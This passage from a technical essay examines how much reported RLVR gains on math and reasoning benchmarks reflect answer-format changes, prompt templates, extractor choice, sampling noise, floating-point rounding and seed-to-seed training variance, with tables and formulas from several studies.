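| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
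| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

Wu and colleagues draw a similar comparison in their own replication and conclude that the model's apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template. That is plausible for random rewards, since the trained model scores about the same as the base model without a template. The model trained with correct rewards still scores 6.3 points higher than that base model. But the two right-hand columns use a corrected base score and an uncorrected trained score, which is what the reader objected to. If the trained models would also do better without the template, these columns understate the gain.

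The highest base score isn't necessarily the fairest, because dropping the template also makes it easier for the model to recall leaked problems. When Wu and colleagues showed it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. On complete problems, the template lowered the score much less, from 72.2% to 50.6%. Some of the 72.2% may therefore be recall, but not all of it can be, because the template also lowered scores on tests newer than the model. Averaged over 16 samples, the score fell from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench and from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025.

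A low base score also doesn't show that training only repaired the format. Training with the format reward brought the model close to the standardised base score. That gain depended on code reasoning, so most of it came from a change in how the model solved problems, even though the final score looks like the result of format repair alone.

In one case, Liu and colleagues' own training run, training raised the score above what any prompt achieved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. The base model solved six with its best prompt. (Their table lists that score as 0.2%, but the average beside it is correct only if the score is 20%.) A difference of seven problems is weak evidence, and this test is one of those that had probably leaked, but a better template would not have closed the gap.

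### Does a better prompt help the trained model too?

Changing the prompt for both models and measuring how far each score moves would test the reader's objection. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that training in a format removes the penalty for using it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained further on chats in this template, scored 83.6% without the template and 82.2% with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score changed by 0.6 points. The template had lowered their base versions' scores by 21.6 and 27.6 points. If training does remove the penalty, $c_1$ is close to zero and the essay's correction is about right. However, Alibaba's training involved much more than RLVR.

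Chang, Zhang and Wu tested this question directly in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (September 2026). They trained several models with GRPO for 100 steps on GSM8K and tested each one before and after training with the same prompts. The default prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs, and a strict scorer accepted only numbers in that position. They then repeated the test with a reworded request and with one solved example.

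| Model | Prompt | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | default | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | reworded | 54.4% | 74.5% | +20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | one example | 55.5% | 72.3% | +16.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | default | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | reworded | 36.9% | 40.3% | +3.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | one example | 39.7% | 43.5% | +3.8 |

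Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's score by 43.3 points and lowered the trained model's by 0.9. For these two models, then, a better prompt did not produce the equal improvement that the reader had suggested was possible.

Even the smaller gains in the table partly reflect changes in answer format. Chang and colleagues also used a lenient scorer, which takes the last number in the response when it finds no answer after the hash signs. Under this scorer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 4.6 points with the default prompt instead of 64.3, and SmolLM2 gained 5.2 instead of 31.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 13.9 points under the strict scorer but lost 0.2 under the lenient one, where it had already scored above 91% before training. In each of three training runs, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct gained about 20 points under the strict scorer and between 3.7 and 4.7 under the lenient one. People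 who read the responses in three of the settings to identify the model's final answer also found smaller gains than the strict scorer showed. Chang and colleagues add that this does not rule out a real improvement.

These models were already instruction-tuned, and GSM8K is easy enough that the larger ones had little room to improve, so the size of the effect won't carry over to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. But the experiment shows that a short RLVR run can produce a 64-point gain in which about 60 points come from a change in where the model writes its answer.

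An unfamiliar format can also be unfair to the trained model. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers, then asked it to mark them with hash signs instead. Before training, 95.5% of its responses followed that request. After training, the share was 35 to 74 percentage points lower in four of five runs and 2.5 points higher in the fifth. In those four runs, nearly all the responses that ignored the request used the box. Testing both models with the same standard prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit the untrained model better.

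### Scoring the same answers twice

Chang and colleagues trained their own models. Lyu (October 2026) measured how much of the gain is format in models that other groups had trained and released, without changing anything the models wrote. The method compares the gain that a public extractor reports with the gain found by a fixed extractor, the broader one that Lyu wrote to treat both models alike. Write $A$ for accuracy:

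$$g_{\text{reported}}=A(\text{trained, public})-A(\text{base, public})$$

$$g_{\text{fixed}}=A(\text{trained, fixed})-A(\text{base, fixed})$$

$$\text{format gain}=g_{\text{reported}}-g_{\text{fixed}},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{\text{format gain}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

On a multiple-choice question, the fixed extractor accepts a letter in the answer box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong, whichever model wrote it.

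Lyu's worked example compares Qwen2.5-7B with the version that Zeng and colleagues trained from it, on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. The same outputs give very different gains:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer box only (two public extractors) | +30.6 |
| Box or stated in the text (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 |
| Box, then any letter in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's extractor) | +1.0 |
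| A line that begins "Answer:" (simple-evals, from OpenAI) | −1.8 |

With the box-only extractors, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, a format share of 68%. The true share is probably higher, because the fixed extractor slightly disadvantaged the base model. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only seven of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen extractor found the correct letter, mostly because the base model had written out the whole option on a separate line. Independent readers who went through the responses to 80 of the questions judged both models right 90% of the time, so on this test reinforcement learning may have improved only where the model writes its answer.

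The loss in the last row is just as misleading. Neither of Lyu's prompts asks for a line beginning "Answer:", and the trained models box their answers instead. Across the three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the simple-evals extractor gave the trained model exactly 0% in 14 of 25 comparisons.

### The pooled result

Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one test, with one prompt and one public extractor. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). All four pairs come from Zeng and colleagues' group and start from 7-billion-parameter models: two from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B.

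The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share, which is the fraction of the reported gain that disappears with the fixed extractor, is 82% (95% interval: 77% to 87%). This interval accounts only for chance in which questions were on the tests. It doesn't account for the choice of models, and three Qwen pairs supply 98.5% of the reported gain.

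The explanation is the same as in the worked example: the base models had mostly stated their answers in a sentence instead of a box. Among the responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The difference was larger, at 34.7% against 81.9%, when Lyu kept only the questions on which neither model hit the token limit. This suggests that the difference wasn't caused by responses being cut off before they reached a box.

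The 82% depends partly on Lyu's choices. The pool includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. The choice of extractor has a larger effect. The two box-only extractors account for 89% of the reported gain in the pool and have format shares of 85% and 83%. The share is 56% for the Qwen extractor, which also looks for letters in the text. The repositories don't use the box-first extractors on these tests, so applying them there was also Lyu's choice.

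The extractor was written for this study and could itself have produced the result. As a check, two language models extracted answers from 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third resolved their disagreements. With these answers, the format share is 77%. The language models matched the fixed extractor's answer in 98.6% of the responses where it had found one. They also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where it had found none. Those answers were more often correct for the trained models, which is why the format share is lower than with the fixed extractor.

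Lyu decided in advance what would count as agreement between the readers and the extractor. The result was inconclusive by that rule because the sample was too small to distinguish 77% from 82%. The difference hardly matters for the larger conclusion, since the readers' interval runs from 70% to 85%. But all three readers are Claude models from Anthropic, which may make the same mistakes, and no person has checked their work.

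### Where the format gain is small

The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it didn't. The base models boxed more of their answers when the prompt asked for it, so the share should be lower in that case if the cause is where models write their answers.

An earlier pilot with a different prompt gave a format share of only 31% for one of the same pairs on MMLU. The base model stated no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the trained model. Accuracy under the fixed extractor therefore rose by 12.4 points, which the method counts as a gain in answers. But when a model stated an answer, it was right 55.8% of the time before training and 56.7% after, so training had mainly taught the model to state an answer. Whether that counts as better reasoning is debatable and can't be determined from the format share.

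The most important exception is a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Lyu applied the same method to it and to a version trained with a recipe called DAPO. The format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, so almost all of the reported gain remained under the fixed extractor. Before generating the outputs, Lyu declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

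The base and trained models in the 32B pair don't show the difference in boxing habits that creates a format gain. When asked to box its answers, the base model did so in 99.2% of its responses, so the extractors missed almost nothing. Without that request, the trained model boxed only 14.8% of its responses. The lack of a difference could be due to the model's size, the DAPO recipe or something else about the pair, and one pair isn't enough to tell which. The only other large pair that Lyu tested, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, had too few usable comparisons to calculate a share.

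A fixed extractor can also understate the trained model's accuracy. In a small pilot on a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the score fell 19 points after training because the trained model put its answers where the extractor didn't search. When the extractor did find an answer, the trained model was right slightly more often than the base model. Lyu kept such cases out of the pool by requiring the extractor to find answers at similar rates in both models' outputs.

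Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, while Zeng and colleagues used their own prompt, a higher temperature and a script based on the Qwen extractor, so none of these figures corrects a published score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Zeng and colleagues report a rise from 38.0% to 56.6%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, Lyu's fixed extractor gave 53.6% before training and 57.4% after. The two scores for the trained model nearly agree, but those for the base model are almost 16 points apart. An unfairly low base score would produce this pattern, but so many settings differ that the pattern is only a reason to retest the released models.

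The 82% is also weak evidence about the mathematics scores on which most RLVR papers rely, because even the base models in Lyu's study box nearly all their readable answers on MATH-500 and GSM8K. In the comparisons with a clear gain on those two tests, the average gain was 8.7 points with the public extractors and 9.9 with the fixed one, so the public ones slightly understated the improvement. Chang and colleagues found a large format gain on GSM8K because they asked for hash signs, which the untrained models often failed to use. Where a model already boxes its answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly does, the prompt template is the more likely cause of a low base score. Rescoring stored outputs can't reveal this, because if the template led the base model to write a wrong answer, that answer is wrong whichever extractor is used.

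## How far does a finished model's score move by chance?

Chance affects a finished model's score in two ways. The model samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The test also contains only some of the problems its writers could have chosen, and the model might have scored higher or lower on another set of the same overall difficulty. Repeating the test shows only the first kind of variation, because the problems stay the same.

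### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that the model would get on the whole pool. If the model answers each of *n* problems once and gets a fraction *p* right, then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

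For 30 problems and a score of 30%, this is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. For 500 problems and a score of 50%, it is 2.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so 30% on an AIME exam is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 14% to 46%. (The rule is rough for such a small test, but a method designed for small samples gives a similar range, 17% to 48%.)

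The formula covers both kinds of chance. To separate them, let *x* be the model's chance of solving a particular problem, and let it answer each problem *K* times:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\Big)$$

Var(*x*) measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and E[*x*(1 − *x*)] is the average variance from sampling an answer. Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows. A model that always solves nine of 30 problems and never solves the rest scores 30% every time, but its standard error is 8.4 points, all from the choice of problems. If it instead had a 30% chance on every problem, all of the error would come from sampling answers, and more repeats would shrink it toward zero.

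Real models lie in between. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 with ten evaluation seeds. The model, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.26 points for one run, so the choice of problems accounts for about √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points.

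| Answers per problem | Error from sampling answers | Error from the choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Repeated runs are also of limited help on programming tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 14 systems five times each on 99 problems. For the median system, differences between problems made up about 74% of the variance, so even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only about 14% compared with a single run.

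The error from the choice of problems is an idealisation, because nobody drew the AIME problems at random from a pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this error is safe to ignore only when the particular questions are what matters, as with a published list of driving-test questions or a set of famous open problems. A claim that a model reasons better is about problems beyond the 30 on the test, so the error still applies.

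Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Miller, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. With ordinary sampling, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions, and repeated runs can remove the other two-thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is the same as for a single sampled run, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

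### Twenty runs of nine models

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the error from sampling directly by running six models with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, using 20 evaluation seeds. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC, and by less on MATH-500.

They call a variation of 5 to 15 points across seeds a "standard deviation", which can't be right for the larger values. The standard deviation of a single run on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has an even chance of solving each problem. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the lowest and highest of 20 runs, which is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. That would make the standard deviation about 4 points, in line with their later measurements. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for five models before any further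 reinforcement learning, from ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 91.5 ± 2.7 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 44.0 ± 4.9 | 51.7 ± 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 56.2 ± 5.7 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 30.0 ± 9.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |

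Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 is still oddly high. With 500 problems, sampling alone can't produce a true standard deviation above 2.2 points, so something else probably changed between those runs.

On AIME, average scores were very unstable with one or two runs but became much steadier with ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests, and they followed this rule when they re-scored published RL models.

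### Temperature, token limits and prompts

The same group varied the sampling settings. A model's average score moved by up to 15 points across eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 points across values of top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most probable tokens. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made scores less stable.

Some of this movement is also due to chance. If one AIME run has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, an average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 5 points even if the setting had no effect. The quoted figures are also the largest from nine models and three tests. Temperature clearly matters for some models, but much of the 8-point movement for top-p could be chance.

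This affects their advice to tune the temperature and top-p separately for each model. Choosing the best of eleven temperatures on the same 30 problems used for the reported score would add about 2.4 points by luck. Tuning on other problems avoids this.

Unlike the effects of random seeds, the effects of token limits and prompts don't average out over repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens in their main tests, and accuracy fell when they reduced the maximum answer length for three reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template and lost accuracy without that template, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the prompt or the limit is unfair to one of the models, running more seeds would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

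Both kinds of variation also appear outside mathematics. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran five models with ten evaluation seeds on BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. Scores were fairly steady for single requests but deviated by up to about 3 points in longer conversations, where an early difference can change every later step. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score on these conversations by at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

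### Which tests were steady for Olmo 3?

The Olmo 3 team measured this variation on a wider range of tests. They ran each of 14 models three times, calculated each model's standard deviation on each test, and averaged over the models. The figures in *Olmo 3*, in points, are:

| Test | Subject | Answers per problem | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 1 | 1.48 |
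| AlpacaEval | chat | 1 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 1 | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 1 | 0.56 |
| Omega | mathematics | 1 | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 32 | 0.54 |
| HumanEvalPlus | programming | 10 | 0.46 |
| AGIEval | exam questions | 1 | 0.43 |
| BigBench-Hard | mixed reasoning | 1 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 10 | 0.29 |
| MBPPPlus | programming | 10 | 0.27 |
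| MATH | mathematics | 1 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 1 | 0.22 |
| PopQA | factual questions | 1 | 0.16 |

The team classes the first three tests as high-variance, the next six as stable and the last five as very stable. But these classes depend on how many answers the team sampled. AIME looks stable only because they averaged 32 answers per problem. With one answer, its standard deviation would be about 0.54 × √32 = 3.1 points, twice that of GPQA. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says LiveCodeBench was noisy but took little computing to run, so the team repeated it ten times to make it stable. Doing this for every test would take a lot of computing, and evaluation already took between 10% and 20% of the computing budget while they developed the 7-billion-parameter model. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) also argues that tests of different sizes, such as AIME 2024 and the 198-question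 GPQA Diamond, need different numbers of repeats.

These standard deviations don't account for the choice of problems. During the reinforcement-learning stage, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model fell from 74.6% to 71.6% on AIME 2024 but rose from 62.7% to 64.6% on AIME 2025. Each score is an average of three runs, so the difference between two scores should have a standard error of about 0.4 points from sampling, if scores vary as much between runs on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. Both changes are much larger than that, so they are probably real for these particular problems, but whether the model appears to have improved or worsened depends on which exam is used.

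### How rounding changes a long answer

A model often gives different answers to the same question even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), which should make its output repeatable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace the differences to rounding.

Most people run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps, both orders give the same result.

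A graphics processor (GPU) adds up huge numbers of such terms for every token. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and the batch size, meaning how many questions they process together. The resulting differences in probability are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model prefers. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model preferred "know" to "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" to "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that token, each run continues from a different text. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long answers in which two tokens are often nearly tied.

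Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
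| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

In BF16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH-500 answers differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its AIME score in BF16 varied at least as much as it did between ordinary sampled runs in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 6.3 points. A single BF16 score at temperature zero therefore depends on chance as much as a single sampled score does.

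Yuan and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that rounding also adds variance when the model samples its answers. With 16 answers per AIME problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Sampling alone would give about 6.3/√16 = 1.6 and 6.3/√64 = 0.8. Rounding seems to change the answers, as a new seed would, without making the average much less certain.

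Random sampling may also explain much of the apparent effect of hardware on scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 for R1-Distill-7B. If each score is an average of ten runs, as in most of their AIME tests, sampling alone would typically put the highest and lowest of five scores for the 7B model about 4.6 points apart. They also compared two evaluation programs, using three seeds per model. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Three runs are too few to show whether the programs caused that gap.

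FP32 makes a result repeatable, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues compromise by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that needs fewer resources and narrows the differences between number formats, but does not guarantee identical outputs. Repeatability helps researchers check each other's work, but it doesn't make a score a better estimate of ability, because an answer that was correct by luck can be reproduced too.

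### Which differences are larger than chance?

A reported gain carries the error of both its scores. If two models take separate 30-problem tests once and both score near 30%, the difference has a standard error of 8.4 × √2 = 11.8 points. It would have to exceed 23 points to fall outside the 95% range. But the base model and the trained model normally take the same test and tend to find the same problems hard, so part of the error from the choice of problems cancels:

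$$\text{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\text{Var}(\bar A)+\text{Var}(\bar B)-\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the two scores, and the covariance measures how far the models agree on which problems are easy. Wang estimated these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH-500, the error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the error from sampling. For HumanEval, a test of 164 short programs, Wang calculated that two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguished from chance, if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either using the pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging is therefore much more useful for measuring a gain than for measuring a single score.

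On AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points per run for both models, sampling alone can produce the following differences about one time in twenty:

| Answers per problem, each model | Difference that sampling can produce (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 1.7 |

A ten-point gain from one run of each model is therefore weak evidence that training helped, even on the 30 problems in the test. An inconclusive result doesn't show that training failed either, since such a test would usually miss a true gain of five points. Shao and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem on AIME 2025 and warned about differences below two points, but that threshold was probably too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that exam, which suggests a threshold nearer four. Most of the changes seen with spurious rewards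 on AIME 2025 could then be due to chance.

The 15.4-point gain that Zeng and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 with 32 answers per problem is well outside this range. The size of the gain on other exams is much less certain. Suppose training makes a model solve five more of the 30 problems every time and changes nothing else. Its gain is 16.7 points with no error from sampling answers, but the choice of problems still gives that gain a standard error of 6.8 points. The 95% range for similar exams therefore runs from about 3 to 30 points.

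*Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's score by 0.5 points on GPQA and 0.8 on AIME 2024. Repeated evaluations of the same two models, from before and after that stage, could easily produce differences this small. The gains of 5.4 points on Omega and 8.4 on IFEval were each more than six times the standard error from sampling.

Chance variation in a finished model's score is unlikely to explain large gains on MATH-500. Even without pairing, and with one answer per problem, two equally good models will rarely differ by more than 6.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, both far more than that. The 7.7-point gap between those two trained models is also larger than 6.2, but it compares one finished model with another, and a second training run with either reward might have produced a better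 or worse model.

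## How much do two runs of the same training recipe differ?

Testing one trained model repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but it can't show how good a model from a second run of the same recipe would be. The second run would use a different data order and different rollouts, and in reinforcement learning such differences build up. One lucky answer early on changes the next update, the updated model generates different rollouts, and those rollouts shape the update after that.

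Someone who wants to use a particular model only needs to know how good that model is, but most RLVR papers make a claim about a recipe. They claim either that RLVR raises the score or that a new variant raises it more than ordinary GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes each named variant as GRPO with one or two parts swapped, so most differences between variants are probably small.

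Suppose each of two methods has *R* training runs, and each finished model answers every problem *K* times. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\Big(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{K}\Big)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between runs due to training, and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ is the standard deviation due to sampling in a test with one answer per problem. The formula leaves out the error from the choice of problems. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 0.8 points and each method has one run, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 1.1 points even with unlimited testing, so it must exceed 2.2 points to fall outside the 95% range.

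Researchers knew about this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues found in 2018 that running the same algorithm with different random seeds could produce learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once they accounted for chance.

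### Thirteen configurations, twelve seeds each

Liang and colleagues applied this lesson to methods that choose or weight the training data. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, so many papers propose ways to concentrate training on more useful problems or responses. Liang and colleagues tested eleven such methods in the same GRPO recipe, along with two controls, ordinary GRPO and a fixed mixture of subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of the 13 configurations on the same 12 seeds, for 156 runs in total.

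Each run lasted 300 steps, with five rollouts per problem, on 15,000 problems split equally between mathematics, logic and science. The score is an average over 12 tests, five in mathematics, four in logic and three in science, with equal weight on each subject. Ordinary GRPO raised it from 42.01% to 49.77%, a gain of 7.76 points with a 95% interval from 7.28 to 8.25. None of the eleven methods clearly beat its control:

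| Method | What it does | Difference from control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | keeps only problems with two or three correct answers out of five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| maxvar | keeps the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| gfpo | keeps the three responses with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages, positive or negative | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
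| ar | gives improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | gives large advantages more weight | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| softmax | does the same with a steeper formula | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | doubles the weight of responses with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| reward_gap | trains more on the subject with the lowest rewards | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| dump_ucb | trains more on subjects with large advantages or few samples so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
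| tscl | trains more on subjects where the reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

The control is ordinary GRPO for the first eight methods and the fixed mixture for the last three. For seven of the eight selection and weighting methods, the interval rules out an advantage of more than one point, at least with this recipe. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an interval including zero doesn't prove a method has no effect.

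The adaptive mixtures look more promising, since all three averages are positive and the interval for dump_ucb only just includes zero. But the two controls also differ from each other. Both draw equally on the three subjects and weight every response equally, so as described they are the same method, yet the fixed mixture scored 49.00% and ordinary GRPO 49.77%. That 0.77-point gap is larger than any adaptive mixture's lead over the fixed mixture, so all three adaptive mixtures scored below ordinary GRPO. Liang and colleagues say only that the fixed mixture belongs to a separate batch of experiments and its score need not match. Some small difference between the batches may affect scores as much as the choice of method does.

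Over the first three seeds, topk had the best score among the selection methods, but over all 12 it lost that lead and fell below ordinary GRPO. Methods can also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. The interval for per's average score implies a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs, compared with 0.8 for ordinary GRPO. One run about 14 points below the other eleven would be enough to produce a standard deviation that large.

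Liang and colleagues also tried maxvar on five other Qwen and Llama models, mostly with three seeds, and its average was slightly below ordinary GRPO's on all five.

### The Llama runs and the choice of tests

On Llama-3.1-8B, again with 12 seeds, ordinary GRPO raised the average from 10.87% to 21.12%. Liang and colleagues report an interval of 7.75 to 12.33 points for this 10.25-point gain. Their interval for the trained score implies a narrower range for the gain, about 9.1 to 11.4 points, but the gain is clear either way. Diffband had the highest average on this model, at 21.98%, and softmax had the lowest, at 18.66%. The published paired intervals, available for three selection methods, all included zero.

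An earlier version of the Llama results had scores of 14% to 16% because the scoring program gave zero for mathematics tests it did not support. Liang and colleagues found the error and excluded those scores.

They also checked whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of tests. They ranked nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three seeds each, by two different averages. The first covered all 12 tests and weighted each subject equally. The second covered five mathematics tests and one science test, a mix closer to what many RLVR papers report. Gfpo and difffilter led on the first average, while topk and diffband led on the second. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse.

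With only nine methods, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation that far from zero, so this is better evidence that the rankings don't agree than that one reverses the other. Some of the disagreement may come from real trade-offs, since diffband had the best logic score and the worst science score. But we would also expect different tests to produce different winners if the methods were equally good and chance decided their order.

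### How large is the spread in other studies?

Several recent papers include a few repeated runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) repeated runs on competitive programming with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Diversity*, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (all 2026) each repeated GRPO training on mathematics with three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) repeated a supervised run that taught a model to reason in Greek. The table shows the standard deviation between runs. The figures for Liang and colleagues come from their published intervals, and the one for *When Correct Solutions Repeat* comes from its three scores.

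| Source | Model | Runs | Score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | average of 12 tests | 0.8 |
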